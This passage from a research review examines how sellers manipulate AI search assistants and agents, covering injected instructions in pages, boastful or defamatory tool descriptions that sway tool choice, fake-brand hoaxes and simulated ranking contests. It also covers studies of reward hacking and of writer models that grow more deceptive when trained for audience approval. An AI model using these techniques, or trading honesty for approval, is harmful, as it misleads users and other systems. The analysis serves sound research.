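| Perplexity, default model | 0 | +26 | +41 | −5 |
| Perplexity, Mistral Large | +18 | +29 | +28 | −32 |
| Perplexity, Claude 3 Opus | −5 | +17 | −7 | −99 |

The paper doesn't explain these figures. The first three appear to show how much a page gains by joining the pages that already attack. The last seems more likely to be each seller's loss when all four attack, compared with when none do. If it were instead the change for the fourth page when it joins, the last seller would do better not to attack, and Claude must have recommended the last honest page almost every time. But the paper reports that Claude often refused to recommend anything when several pages attacked.

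On that reading, Bing comes close to a prisoner's dilemma. The first attacker doesn't raise its own rate but lowers its rivals' rates, and the second and third each gain about 30 points by joining. When all four attack, each one's recommendation rate is 16 points lower than if nobody had. In the earlier example, the sellers lost because they wasted work competing for a prize of fixed size. Here, adding an instruction takes almost no work, but all four lose because the assistant makes fewer recommendations.

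The evidence for a dilemma is weaker on Claude. Only the second attacker clearly gains, and the loss when everyone attacks is nearly total. A seller that expected its rivals to respond would have good reason not to start attacking. On Claude, the first and third figures don't support the researchers' claim that sellers gain by attacking no matter how many others already do. If the final figure is a collective loss, the charts don't directly show the last seller's incentive either.

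These results describe assistants as they were in 2024. Nestaas and colleagues told the affected companies about the attacks in March of that year, and Microsoft changed Bing to block them. Bing also changed in other ways during the study. Until April, it read only about 400 characters of each test page, and afterwards it could read thousands. The researchers think the study probably can't be repeated exactly. The E-GEO experiments used newer models, but these ranked fixed lists and didn't search the web, so the experiments don't show how newer live assistants would respond.

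### Choosing between tools

AI agents also choose between software tools, such as two flight-search services. A tool's maker supplies its name, a description and a specification of the inputs it accepts. Under common standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, this is all the information the model has about the tool when it chooses. A tool description is therefore much like a product listing, except that the user may never see it.

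Nestaas and colleagues tested whether manipulated descriptions could sway which tools GPT-4 and Claude 3 models chose, using tools described as fetching news. Some offered news from a single source, such as the BBC or CNN, and one offered a neutral selection from many. A manipulated description made a tool up to 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as the other news tools, and in some cases raised its selection rate from 0% to over 90%. Calling a tool the best news source on the internet had little effect, but extreme claims worked, such as accusing the makers of all the other tools of serious crimes. Such claims could succeed without telling the model which tool to use, so a filter that looks only for commands would miss them.

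Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo behaved differently when several tools attacked. Claude normally chose the neutral tool. A single attacker could override that preference, but when several attacked, Claude went back to the neutral tool or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the neutral tool. Each of the other tools always gained by attacking GPT-4 Turbo, but when several attacked, they were chosen less often overall.

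In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared tools that differed only in their descriptions. They took 258 requests from a public test of tool use, each with one suitable tool, and added a copy of that tool that worked identically but had an edited description. They ran every request twice, swapping the order of the tools, because a tool's position can affect whether a model uses it. When the two tools were identical, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small free model, never used the second.

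The table shows how often each model correctly used the edited tool, divided by how often it correctly used the original. A value of 1 means no preference.

| Text added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A request to call the tool whenever possible | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| A claim to be the most effective tool for the purpose | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Both the request and the claim | 7.5 | 7.8 |
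| A claim that the tool is actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| An example of how to use the tool | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| The name of a well-known company as its developer | 1.3 to 1.4 | About 1.0 |
| A claim of many users worldwide | 1.3 | About 1.0 |

Combining several edits raised the ratio to more than 11 on both models. The usage example, the only addition that helps a model use the tool, had the smallest effect on GPT-4.1. The most effective additions were claims that any tool maker could easily write, which is the problem described in the theory of cheap talk.

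The edits also offset much of the bias towards the first tool. Across both orders, Qwen used the tool with the request and the claim in 66.9% of cases. Qwen must therefore have used that tool in at least a third of the cases where it came second, even if it did so every time the tool came first.

In a larger test, ten models correctly used tools with an assertive description in 81.8% of cases and the originals in 7.3%. When the competing tool had the combined edits instead, the figures were 36.8% and 38.3%. Most of the advantage therefore disappears when both makers use the technique.

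None of this harmed the users in the experiment. The two tools did the same thing, and for the edits in the table the models still completed about as many requests correctly. It is also easiest to get a model to choose a tool over an identical copy, because there is no real difference to weigh against the claim. This may be why a boast was enough here but not for the news tools in the earlier tests. Neither study measured how much worse a tool could be and still be chosen because of its description. Researchers would need to pair good tools with worse ones and edit the descriptions of the worse ones to find out.

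### The hot-dog champion

In 2026, BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested live assistants without using hidden instructions. He published a ranking of the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists on his personal website, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. He put himself first, followed by invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to take part. He said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, though Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that it may have been slower to find the page.

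The lack of a control group hardly matters because Germain made up the contest. An assistant that described it could only have got the story from his page or from someone repeating it. The test doesn't show how the page would have fared against competition. Gizmodo points out that search interest in the topic was essentially zero, so one page was enough to dominate it.

A query with few reliable sources is sometimes called a *data void*. If only one page addresses the query, it can supply the whole answer, with no other page to contradict it. Data voids may be common, since Google has said that about 15% of searches in 2025 were new to it, according to BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*, though some of these may have been unusual ways of asking common questions. Long, specific requests, like those in the E-GEO shopping experiments, probably lead to data voids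 more often than short ones.

Attempts to repeat the hot-dog test had mixed results. Germain wrote a second page about traffic police who were champions at hula-hooping, and Google's AI Overview repeated it when Scientific American's interviewer looked it up during their conversation. Business Insider reporter Katie Notopoulos tried to replace Germain as hot-dog champion by publishing an article about a later contest, but the assistant still named him. He thinks this was mainly because the BBC and several blogs had repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. By then the topic was no longer a data void, so Notopoulos's article had to compete with more sources.

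Gizmodo later found that Google's AI Overview no longer named any champion, and ChatGPT described the story as coming from a misleading or humorous source. Gizmodo took this as a sign that the companies had noticed the hoax. But the assistants could also have changed their answers because their searches now returned news articles about it. Correcting the answer to one famous query wouldn't protect anyone who asks about an obscure insurance company.

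Google and OpenAI told Germain they already knew about the problem and were working on it. Google also said that its AI Overviews were "99% spam-free", according to BGR, but even if that is true, the remaining 1% could be concentrated in rare queries. Google's May update to its spam policy addressed the issue more directly, although Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* describes it as a clarification of existing rules. Producers can read in the updated policy what Google may punish, but the update doesn't change how the model evaluates a page it has found.

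### A deodorant that didn't exist

Marketplace, an American business programme, drew attention to a similar test by Deana Burke, a marketer and writer who invented a deodorant brand called Morrowen. According to it-daily's *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf*, she bought a web address for $11.25 on July 2 and built a three-page site in about an hour. The site used specific search terms, including the names of two ingredients, and one page compared magnesium with baking soda for sensitive skin. She also published one post on Substack, a newsletter platform, but used no fake reviews or paid coverage.

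About three weeks later, ChatGPT began recommending the deodorant. The most detailed figures come from Dataiads, which sells to online retailers and has an interest in the subject. ChatGPT named Morrowen first in all four answers to two rare queries, and once placed it directly above a real, clinically tested brand. On thirteen common queries, the established brand Native stayed dominant. This suggests that a new page can get a product recommended where there is little competition without affecting answers to the questions most shoppers ask. But four answers are too few to estimate how often that would happen.

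Accounts differ on which assistants recommended the fake deodorant brand. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and other language models did, while Dataiads says that Claude and Gemini never named it. An assistant that doesn't name a fake brand may have judged it unreliable or may never have found it, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

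For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Ahrefs, which sells search optimisation software, spread false stories about an invented brand and published an official page of questions and answers that assistants could use instead. Perplexity and Grok repeated the false stories as fact. ChatGPT mostly relied on the official page. Claude never repeated the stories, but it couldn't see any of the content and kept saying that the brand didn't exist. ChatGPT may have done better here than in the hot-dog test partly because it had an official page to use, whereas nothing initially contradicted the hot-dog story.

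The marketing agency Fractl put an invented company directly into simulated search results, next to five real competitors, so the outcome didn't depend on whether models found it by searching. Six of the nine models recommended it in 94% to 100% of runs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones*. Two others recommended it less often or added caveats. Only Claude Fable 5, the newest model tested, consistently left it out, explaining that it couldn't verify the company. Models can therefore resist this kind of manipulation even after reading the page. The same caution could also make it harder for a real new company to get its first recommendation, but Fractl's test didn't include one.

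## Simulations of repeated competition among producers

When a rewritten listing takes first place, the displaced seller can rewrite its own listing in response. Few of the experiments so far let sellers respond. In simulations, language models play the producers, and researchers can run dozens of rounds while keeping everything else constant. Researchers have mostly wanted to know whether pages become more alike, whether quality falls, and who wins.

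### One round of CHASE

CHASE, by Gao and colleagues, tests for a Goodhart effect more directly than the other simulations do. It starts with pages from C-SEO Bench, covering 20 queries in each of six domains, with five to ten pages per query. Each round has four steps.

1. *Rank.* Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the pages for each query five times, in a new random order each time. A page's result is its average rank.
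2. *Find what the winners share.* The top 10% of pages count as winners. A program measures 25 features of every page, such as its word count, headings, citations and similarity to the query. It then fits a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight for how well it separates winners from losers, and keeps the five features with the largest weights. The winners' averages on those five are the target profile.
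3. *Rewrite.* Winners leave their pages alone. Each loser has, on average, a 29% chance of rewriting in any round. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini does the rewriting, with instructions to move the five features towards the profile, keep all the facts and invent nothing. The program rejects a rewrite if its length differs from the old version's by more than half.
4. *Evaluate.* At the start and at every fifth round, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scores each page from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The average of the three is the page's quality.

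The revised pages go into the next round, and a run lasts 20 rounds. Gao and colleagues ran each domain with five random seeds. They used models from three companies because a judge may favour text from its own model family. They also checked that rank is a fair stand-in for visibility. When the ranker wrote answers with citations, a page it cited had outranked a page it left out about 85% of the time.

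### Quality-ranking alignment

The pages are bound to move towards the profile, because the rewriting model has instructions to move them. What the simulation can reveal is whether the pages nearest the profile are also good. *Quality-ranking alignment* measures this:

alignment = Spearman correlation between (−distance from the profile) and quality.

The distance is the straight-line distance across the five selected features. With the minus sign, a higher value means a smaller distance. A Spearman correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

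In an invented example, pages A, B, C and D are ranked from best to worst. Their order from closest to furthest from the profile is A, C, B, D, so the alignment is 0.8. D's producer then rewrites it, and it becomes the closest page. The order is now D, A, C, B, and the alignment is −0.4. The pages' quality hasn't changed, but a producer who imitates the closest page is now imitating the worst one.

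In the simulation, alignment fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average.

| Domain | Alignment at start | Alignment at round 20 | Change | Quality at start | Quality at round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | −0.047 | 3.514 | 3.621 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | −0.067 | 2.270 | 2.226 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | −0.018 | 3.018 | 2.838 |
| Web questions | 0.202 | 0.095 | −0.107 | 2.913 | 2.833 |
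| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | −0.104 | 2.195 | 2.190 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | −0.065 | 3.032 | 3.029 |

Quality rose in retail and hardly changed in news or debate. It fell most in books, by 0.18 points on the five-point scale, although alignment fell least there.

Alignment was still positive in every domain at the end, but it had been weak from the start, so matching the winners' features was a poor guide to quality even before any optimisation. If closeness to the profile and quality are roughly normally distributed, the closer of two random pages is also the better one about 54 times in 100 at the average starting alignment of 0.122, and about 52 times in 100 at the final average of 0.054.

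About four fifths of the total decline in average alignment across domains had occurred by round 5, when the average was 0.068. The average then moved up and down. In news, alignment was 0.191 in round 15 and 0.060 in round 20, so the simulation would have shown an overall rise in that domain if it had stopped at round 15.

The measure's name can also mislead, because the measure compares quality with closeness to a five-feature profile that the ranker isn't given. The ranker is given whole pages, so it might keep putting good pages first even as the profile became a worse description of them. Gao and colleagues don't report the plain correlation between rank and quality, although their simulation produces both numbers.

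### What the controls can attribute to ranking

To test whether repeated rewriting weakens the link to quality whatever the target, Gao and colleagues ran a control in which the same model rewrote pages towards random targets. In retail, alignment fell by 0.047 in the main simulation but rose by 0.001 in the control. In debate, it fell by 0.065 in the main simulation but rose by 0.014 in the control. In news, it fell in both, by 0.104 in the main simulation and 0.036 in the control. They attribute the larger declines in the main simulation to producers chasing what the ranker rewards, though by this comparison about a third of the decline in news would have happened anyway.

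The attribution is plausible, but the control has only three seeds per domain, and its starting points don't match those of the main runs. In debate, alignment began at 0.104 in the main simulation and at 0.009 in the control. In a third version, which gave every loser the same 30% chance of rewriting, it began at 0.050 and ended at −0.049. All three starting figures describe pages that nobody had rewritten yet, but they differ by up to 0.095, which is more than the 0.065 fall in the main debate simulation. The runs may have used different samples of queries, or the control may have used its own random targets to measure distance. In either case, subtracting one decline from the other gives only a rough estimate of the effect of ranking.

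One likely mechanism is the lottery that decides who rewrites, regardless of quality. As rounds pass, a page's closeness to the profile depends less on how its author first wrote it and more on how often it was picked. This would be a causal Goodhart effect, like padding an answer. Outside a simulation, the choice to optimise isn't random. Alignment could rise if the makers of good products are also the keenest optimisers, but it could fall much further than it did here if optimising appeals most to sellers who can't compete on the product.

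### Weak points in the simulated market

Each domain has 20 queries with five to ten pages per query, which gives only 100 to 200 pages and 10 to 20 winners. These are very few winners for estimating 25 weights, so the producers are partly responding to noise. When Gao and colleagues moved the cut-off for winning, the old and new sets of selected features overlapped by about 40%, compared with 11% for random sets. None of the 25 features measures whether a page is accurate. The distance formula, as written, also doesn't put the features on a common scale, so a difference of 100 words would outweigh any difference in a ratio that runs from 0 to 1.

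An audit of 3,472 rewrites found invented content in 3.4% of them. Some instructions encourage this. For example, a page with too few quotations gets an instruction to add quotations from experts, along with the general rule against inventing any. The share of rewrites that passed the audit didn't fall over time, which Gao and colleagues take as evidence that errors weren't accumulating. But the audit compares each rewrite only with the version just before it, so an invented fact stays on the page and passes every later check. A page that never won would go through about six rewrites in 20 rounds. If each rewrite carried an independent 3.4% risk, about 18% of such pages would contain at least one invention by the end. The judge might not detect it, because it scored accuracy from the text alone. Three people also rated 60 pages, and their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.58.

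Producers in CHASE also get unusually clear feedback. They learn the ranker's order for every page, averaged over five tries. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a critical survey from 2026, describes a test of four live engines over 45 days. When an engine was asked the same question on two days, only about 34% to 42% of all the sources it cited across the two days appeared on both. The overlap was similar when the question was repeated within a day. Real producers would therefore need many repeated queries to get feedback as clear as in CHASE, and would probably adapt more slowly.

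Real producers might also adapt more cleverly than CHASE's, which don't plan ahead. In CHASE, no producers join or leave the market, whereas *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) simulates 20 rounds in which newly generated pages make up a growing share of the collection. CHASE's ranker is also fixed. A real operator who noticed the drift could retrain the ranker, which might restore the alignment or set off the cycles possible under performative prediction.

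### Copying the winner

Pages in CHASE ("Content Homogenization under rAnking Signal Exploitation") hardly became more alike, despite the name. Gao and colleagues measured the average similarity in meaning between pages for the same query, on a scale where 1 means identical. Over 20 rounds, the largest increase was 0.014, in video games, while similarity in retail fell by 0.011.

Simulated producers converge when they can read each other's pages. *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator, later renamed LEMSS, in which four or five copies of a small language model compete to rank highest for one query over 30 rounds. All the copies in a game start from the same document. After each round, they see the ranking and their rivals' documents, but not how the ranker works, and revise their own documents. To make the copies behave differently, the researchers gave each a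 persona, such as a student or a professional editor.

Losing producers imitated winners. Over the rounds, the top two documents grew more similar to each other, and each round's winner grew more similar to the previous one. When Google's Gemma 2 played all five producers, only about 2.5 of the five documents were still distinct by the end, because the other players had essentially copied another player's document. Meta's Llama 3.1 copied less. Researchers saw students copy winners in the same way in 2017, and *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports the pattern in contests that mix people with models.

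The language models' documents were more similar to one another than students' documents were in an earlier contest with the same ranker, and Mordo and colleagues conclude that models copy even more than people do. But the difference was small. After seven rounds, when the students stopped, the students had 3.8 distinct documents out of four on average, and the models had 3.6 or 3.75, depending on the prompt. Identical models would also write alike without seeing each other's work.

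The contrast with CHASE suggests that convergence depends on what producers can see. Producers in LEMSS receive the winning text, while those in CHASE receive five target numbers, and two pages can have the same length and number of headings while discussing different things. Producers on the real web can read whatever ranks first, as in LEMSS, but they have different products and different facts to report, as in CHASE. A language-model ranker could make pages more similar, because such rankers tend to favour text written by language models, which gives every producer a reason to have a model write their pages.

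Copying did little damage to quality in LEMSS. Three raters checked winning documents for keyword stuffing and spam, and a document's grade was how many of the three found it valid. In the four-player games, the models' grades ranged from 2.3 to 2.7 with no clear trend, while the students' ranged from 2.05 to 2.15. In the five-player games, grades fell slightly over the 30 rounds. The raters saw only the top document from every second round, so they would have missed a decline further down the ranking.

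The researchers also tried telling the models not to copy. A larger number of distinct documents survived, but the winners were less relevant and of lower quality in most rounds. Copying spreads whatever the winner does well, so forbidding it can make individual documents worse.

Changing the model that wrote the documents had a large effect on these results, but changing the ranker had almost none. This is surprising because in theoretical work, including *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, the ranking function is the main source of producers' incentives. However, all three rankers scored documents by their similarity to the query, two by meaning and one by shared words. None was a language model that reads the candidates together and chooses among them, so the result doesn't show that an operator's choice of ranker is unimportant.

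### Who wins

In a typical game of the students' contest, the best player won about 4.6 of the 7 rounds, or 2.62 times an equal share. In the language models' contest, the best player won about 10.5 of 30 rounds, or 1.4 times an equal share. Mordo and colleagues interpret this as wins being spread more evenly among the models.

The paper's benchmark for pure luck is a ratio of 1, which is too low. When four equal players win at random, one of them will usually win more than a quarter of the rounds. The luckiest player's ratio averages about 1.8 in a seven-round game and about 1.4 in a 30-round game. So some students really were better than their rivals, while the language models' result is what chance alone would produce. Copies of one model with different personas had no lasting advantage over each other, much like the identical sellers in the prisoner's dilemma.

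Advantages appear when the producers differ. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025) entered editing bots built on GPT-4o in contests against students. They tried 192 prompts and kept two that worked well. One shows the bot pairs of documents with the better-ranked one marked, and the other shows it whole rankings. They measured the places a document gained as a share of the places it could have gained, so moving from fourth to second scores two thirds.

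The researchers first inserted the bots' edits into records of past contests. With a ranker that compares meanings, the bots gained 0.24 and 0.34 on this measure, while the students' documents lost about 0.1. The researchers then ran a live contest on 15 queries without telling the students that bots were competing. The bots still did better than the students, but their gains shrank to 0.10 and 0.05. The students averaged 0.03 and −0.01.

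A likely reason is that students in the live contest could respond to the bots, while those in the old records couldn't. However, a bot tested on the old records also always had room to climb, because it edited every document except the top-ranked one, whereas a live bot that reached first place could rise no further.

Raters found the bots' documents relevant to the query 80% of the time, compared with about 65% for the students'. Quality depended on the prompt. When the prompt showed whole rankings, raters judged 91% of the bot's documents valid, compared with 73% of its student rivals'. When it showed pairs, they judged 82% of the bot's documents valid, compared with 93% of its rivals'. A bot could therefore outrank people without writing worse pages.

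Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) report in *RLRF* that models trained on a ranker's past rankings beat models that were only given good prompts, even under rankers they hadn't trained on.

Knowing what rivals have written also helps. In *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a small model reads all five pages competing for an answer and chooses which of 15 rewriting styles to combine for one of them. When no rival page was rewritten, this raised the page's share of the answer from 20.0% to 32.6%, compared with 27.2% for AutoGEO's rules, which ignore rivals. Rewriting between one and four of the other pages as well reduced the gains, but the method that took rivals into account lost its advantage most slowly.

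Those rivals rewrote their pages once and never responded, so the experiment measures how well a method works against other rewritten pages, but not how competition develops over repeated rounds. If all five pages used the best method, the average gain would be zero, as with the listings in C-SEO Bench, and each producer would have to keep monitoring the other four.

### Readers that adapt too

Few simulations let the machine reader learn as well. *OpenIIR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) describes one in which 20 simulated content producers face 20 credibility detectors for 50 generations. Producers score well when detectors fail to reject their false claims, and detectors score well when they reject false claims but not true ones. After each generation, the program samples the next one according to these scores and makes small random changes to the agents' prompts, search settings and personas, but not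 to the underlying language model. Zerhoudi presents the run as a demonstration of the software and reports no results from it, so it doesn't yet show which side stays ahead.

*SafeReview* (2026) trains two models against each other, an attacker and a reviewer that scores scientific papers. The attacker learns to write the kind of instructions that authors hide in their papers to raise the score. The reviewer then trains on fresh attacks from the improved attacker, learning to give a paper the same score with the instruction as without it. Training alternates between the two for several rounds. In the researchers' tests, a reviewer trained once on a fixed set of attacks remained vulnerable to new ones aimed at its weaknesses.

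This setup has one attacker and no competing authors. Its training goal is unusually clear because a hidden instruction adds nothing to a paper, so the right score is the one the paper would have had without it. A rewritten page's original rank is not always the right target, because some rewritten pages deserve a higher rank. A ranker trained to give every page the same position before and after a rewrite would also learn to ignore improvements.

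## Writer models trained against machine audiences

Most of the simulated producers were language models following a prompt, and competing didn't change the models themselves. A producer can also train a writer model on a machine reader's scores. Over thousands of rounds, the writer learns the reader's preferences, including any unrelated to quality, without anyone having to identify them. AutoGEO's small writer model was trained partly in this way.

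Reward hacking applies here in its original sense. The writer is the policy, the reader's approval is the proxy reward, and the user's interest is the true reward, which training never measures. Wang and colleagues point out that when an AI judge supplies the reward, the writer also learns to satisfy the judge's blind spots.

### How much optimisation a proxy can take

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a classic study by three OpenAI researchers, examines how the true reward changes as a model optimises a proxy for it. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model (a model that scores answers). This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict its choices. The researchers then optimised answers against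 a proxy and tracked the gold score.

The experiments used two optimisation methods. *Best-of-n* selection samples *n* answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights to raise the proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is larger the further the model's output has moved from what it would originally have written. For best-of-n it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

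best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. With illustrative values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, picking the best of 1,000 drafts gives a KL divergence of 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91. So *d* is 2.43, and the gold score is 2.43 × (0.8 − 0.2 × 2.43) = 0.76.

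| Drafts to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 0.80 (the peak) |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.53 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten drafts. A developer who could see the gold score would stop at about 147 drafts, but a seller who earns money from the proxy score has no reason to stop there.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it successfully predicted results for up to 60,000. Results for individual questions are much noisier than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's top-scoring draft among ten was "A sponge". Among 100 drafts, it was an answer about a tornado, which the gold model scored far lower. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above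 the sponge. The gold model is a stand-in for people, and the experiment can't detect the gold model's own errors.

If the errors are normally distributed, selecting for lucky errors can't explain the fall, because the gold score would keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy score. The researchers attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score declined less under optimisation. A penalty for moving too far from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

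Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a fraction *p* of all answers suit any one prompt, and the developer has *M* comparisons between pairs of answers. If the KL divergence is at most *K*, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

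σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

With σ = 1, *p* = 0.01 and 10,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 5.3 and the ceiling is 3.3. Optimisation beyond a KL divergence of 5.3, about what picking the best of 550 drafts gives, cannot raise the ceiling. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.5. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the predicted pattern accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in gains. An operator that collects more human feedback can therefore expect its ranker to stay useful under heavier optimisation, but each further improvement needs several times as much data.

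### Writing snippets for an AI overview

In *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, Smirnov (2026) trained a writer against a simplified search assistant. The writer, a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, rewrote snippets (the short extracts a search engine shows with each result). Smirnov ran about 3,000 product searches through a real search engine and kept those with at least seven complete results. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano acted as the assistant and picked the three most relevant results. The writer received a reward when the assistant picked its snippet.

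Left to itself, the writer made its snippets longer than its rivals', and the assistant picked them more often. Smirnov treated this as reward hacking, since search engines limit the length of snippets, and added a reward for keeping to the original length. (In the E-GEO experiments, longer product descriptions had no such advantage, so a preference for length may depend on the model or the type of text.)

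Training worked only when the writer could see the competing snippets as well as its own. Smirnov concludes that the assistant's preference for a snippet depends on how it compares with its rivals. But the competing snippets also gave the writer material to copy. In one example, the assistant had ignored Walmart's snippet for Starbucks gift cards in all seven trials. One successful rewrite described the cards as ready for "delivery or in-store pick-up", a phrase from Best Buy's snippet. The reward did not depend on whether Walmart offered either. Smirnov had tried rewarding similarity to the original snippet, but left this out of the main experiments because it slowed learning.

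Copying also lets outsiders influence what the writer produces. Smirnov planted a harmful claim about watch straps in a rival's snippet, the writer repeated it in its own snippet, and the assistant cited that snippet. This was a single example, but a company that automates its writing this way could publish a competitor's false claim as its own.

The training also worked against GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano, but not against GPT-5 mini. Smirnov shuffled parts of the search results and found that GPT-5 mini's choices depended most on the web address, which the writer model couldn't change. That may be why training failed, though Smirnov notes that a larger writer model or another training method might have succeeded.

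A different reward can make the same kind of training useful. *Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses documents for which people have labelled queries as relevant or irrelevant. The reward depends on how a rewrite changes the search engine's results for both kinds of query, and the aim is to make each document easier to find for the queries it answers. A library or a company could use this method on its own collection, but a seller competing for customers has less reason to care whether its page also appears for irrelevant queries.

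### Moloch's Bargain

None of this work measured whether writers become less honest as they learn to win approval. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this in three tasks. The writer produced a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign speech from a candidate's biography, or a social media post from a news article, and was always instructed to stay faithful to the source. The writers were Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small free models, and each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

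For each source, the writer produced two messages. Twenty simulated customers, voters or users, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read both, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writer in one of two ways:

- *Rejection fine-tuning* discards the less popular message and trains the writer to reproduce the more popular one, along with the reasoning that led to it.
- *Text feedback* does the same but also trains the writer to predict the audience's comments, which may tell it what made a message work.

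The table shows how the trained writers did against the original ones. A gain of 6.3 points means the audience preferred the trained writer's message 56.3% of the time. The other columns give the percentage of messages that a detector, GPT-4o, flagged for each kind of misconduct. "RFT" is rejection fine-tuning and "TF" is text feedback.

| Task and writer | Approval gain (RFT, TF) | Misconduct | Before training | After RFT | After TF |
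|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.1, +0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +6.3, +5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +2.4, +3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| | | Populism | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.2, +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| | | Populism | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | +5.4, +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
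| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.8, +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama. The version trained with rejection fine-tuning had the 6.3% increase in sales and a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14.0% rise came from the version trained with text feedback. The abstract's election figures combine Llama's gain in vote share with Qwen's rises in misconduct. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single trained model.

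Llama's 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. El and Zou ran the detector three times, and in two runs it flagged exactly the same share of pitches before and after training, so this result is close to null. The rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media is much more convincing. It went from about 17 posts to 49, and all three runs agree closely.

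### What the detectors looked for

The disinformation detector checked for any number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained writer's post put the figure at 80. The detector would also flag a correct figure from another source, and would miss a false claim with no number. The populism detector looked for charged language such as "take back", which could fairly reflect how some candidates talk.

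The misrepresentation detector checked whether a pitch recommended, justified or played down conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive, which isn't quite the same as checking whether the pitch is true. The paper's example is a straightforward falsehood, in which a pitch calls a watch case silicone although the product description doesn't mention silicone.

El and Zou compared each detector's verdicts with human judgement on 20 messages. Agreement was good except for unsafe encouragement, where the detector and the humans disagreed on four. But 20 messages are very few for checking a detector of behavior that occurs in 1–2% of messages.

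Misconduct fell in two of the 20 combinations of writer, training method and type of misconduct, both for Llama's disinformation on social media. El and Zou then repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Every trained writer again gained approval, but misconduct fell in seven combinations. On average, misrepresentation and populism still rose by almost a fifth, while election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

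The paper describes these results as a trade of honesty for competitive success. Qwen's sales pitches don't fit that description well, since flagged pitches rose by more than half with rejection fine-tuning while approval barely moved. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to what the audience likes. The study had no control group of writers trained on randomly chosen messages, which would have helped separate those changes from the effect of selecting for audience approval. It does show that telling a writer to stay truthful doesn't reliably keep its error rate steady when the training reward ignores truth.

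### Whether the audience resembles anyone

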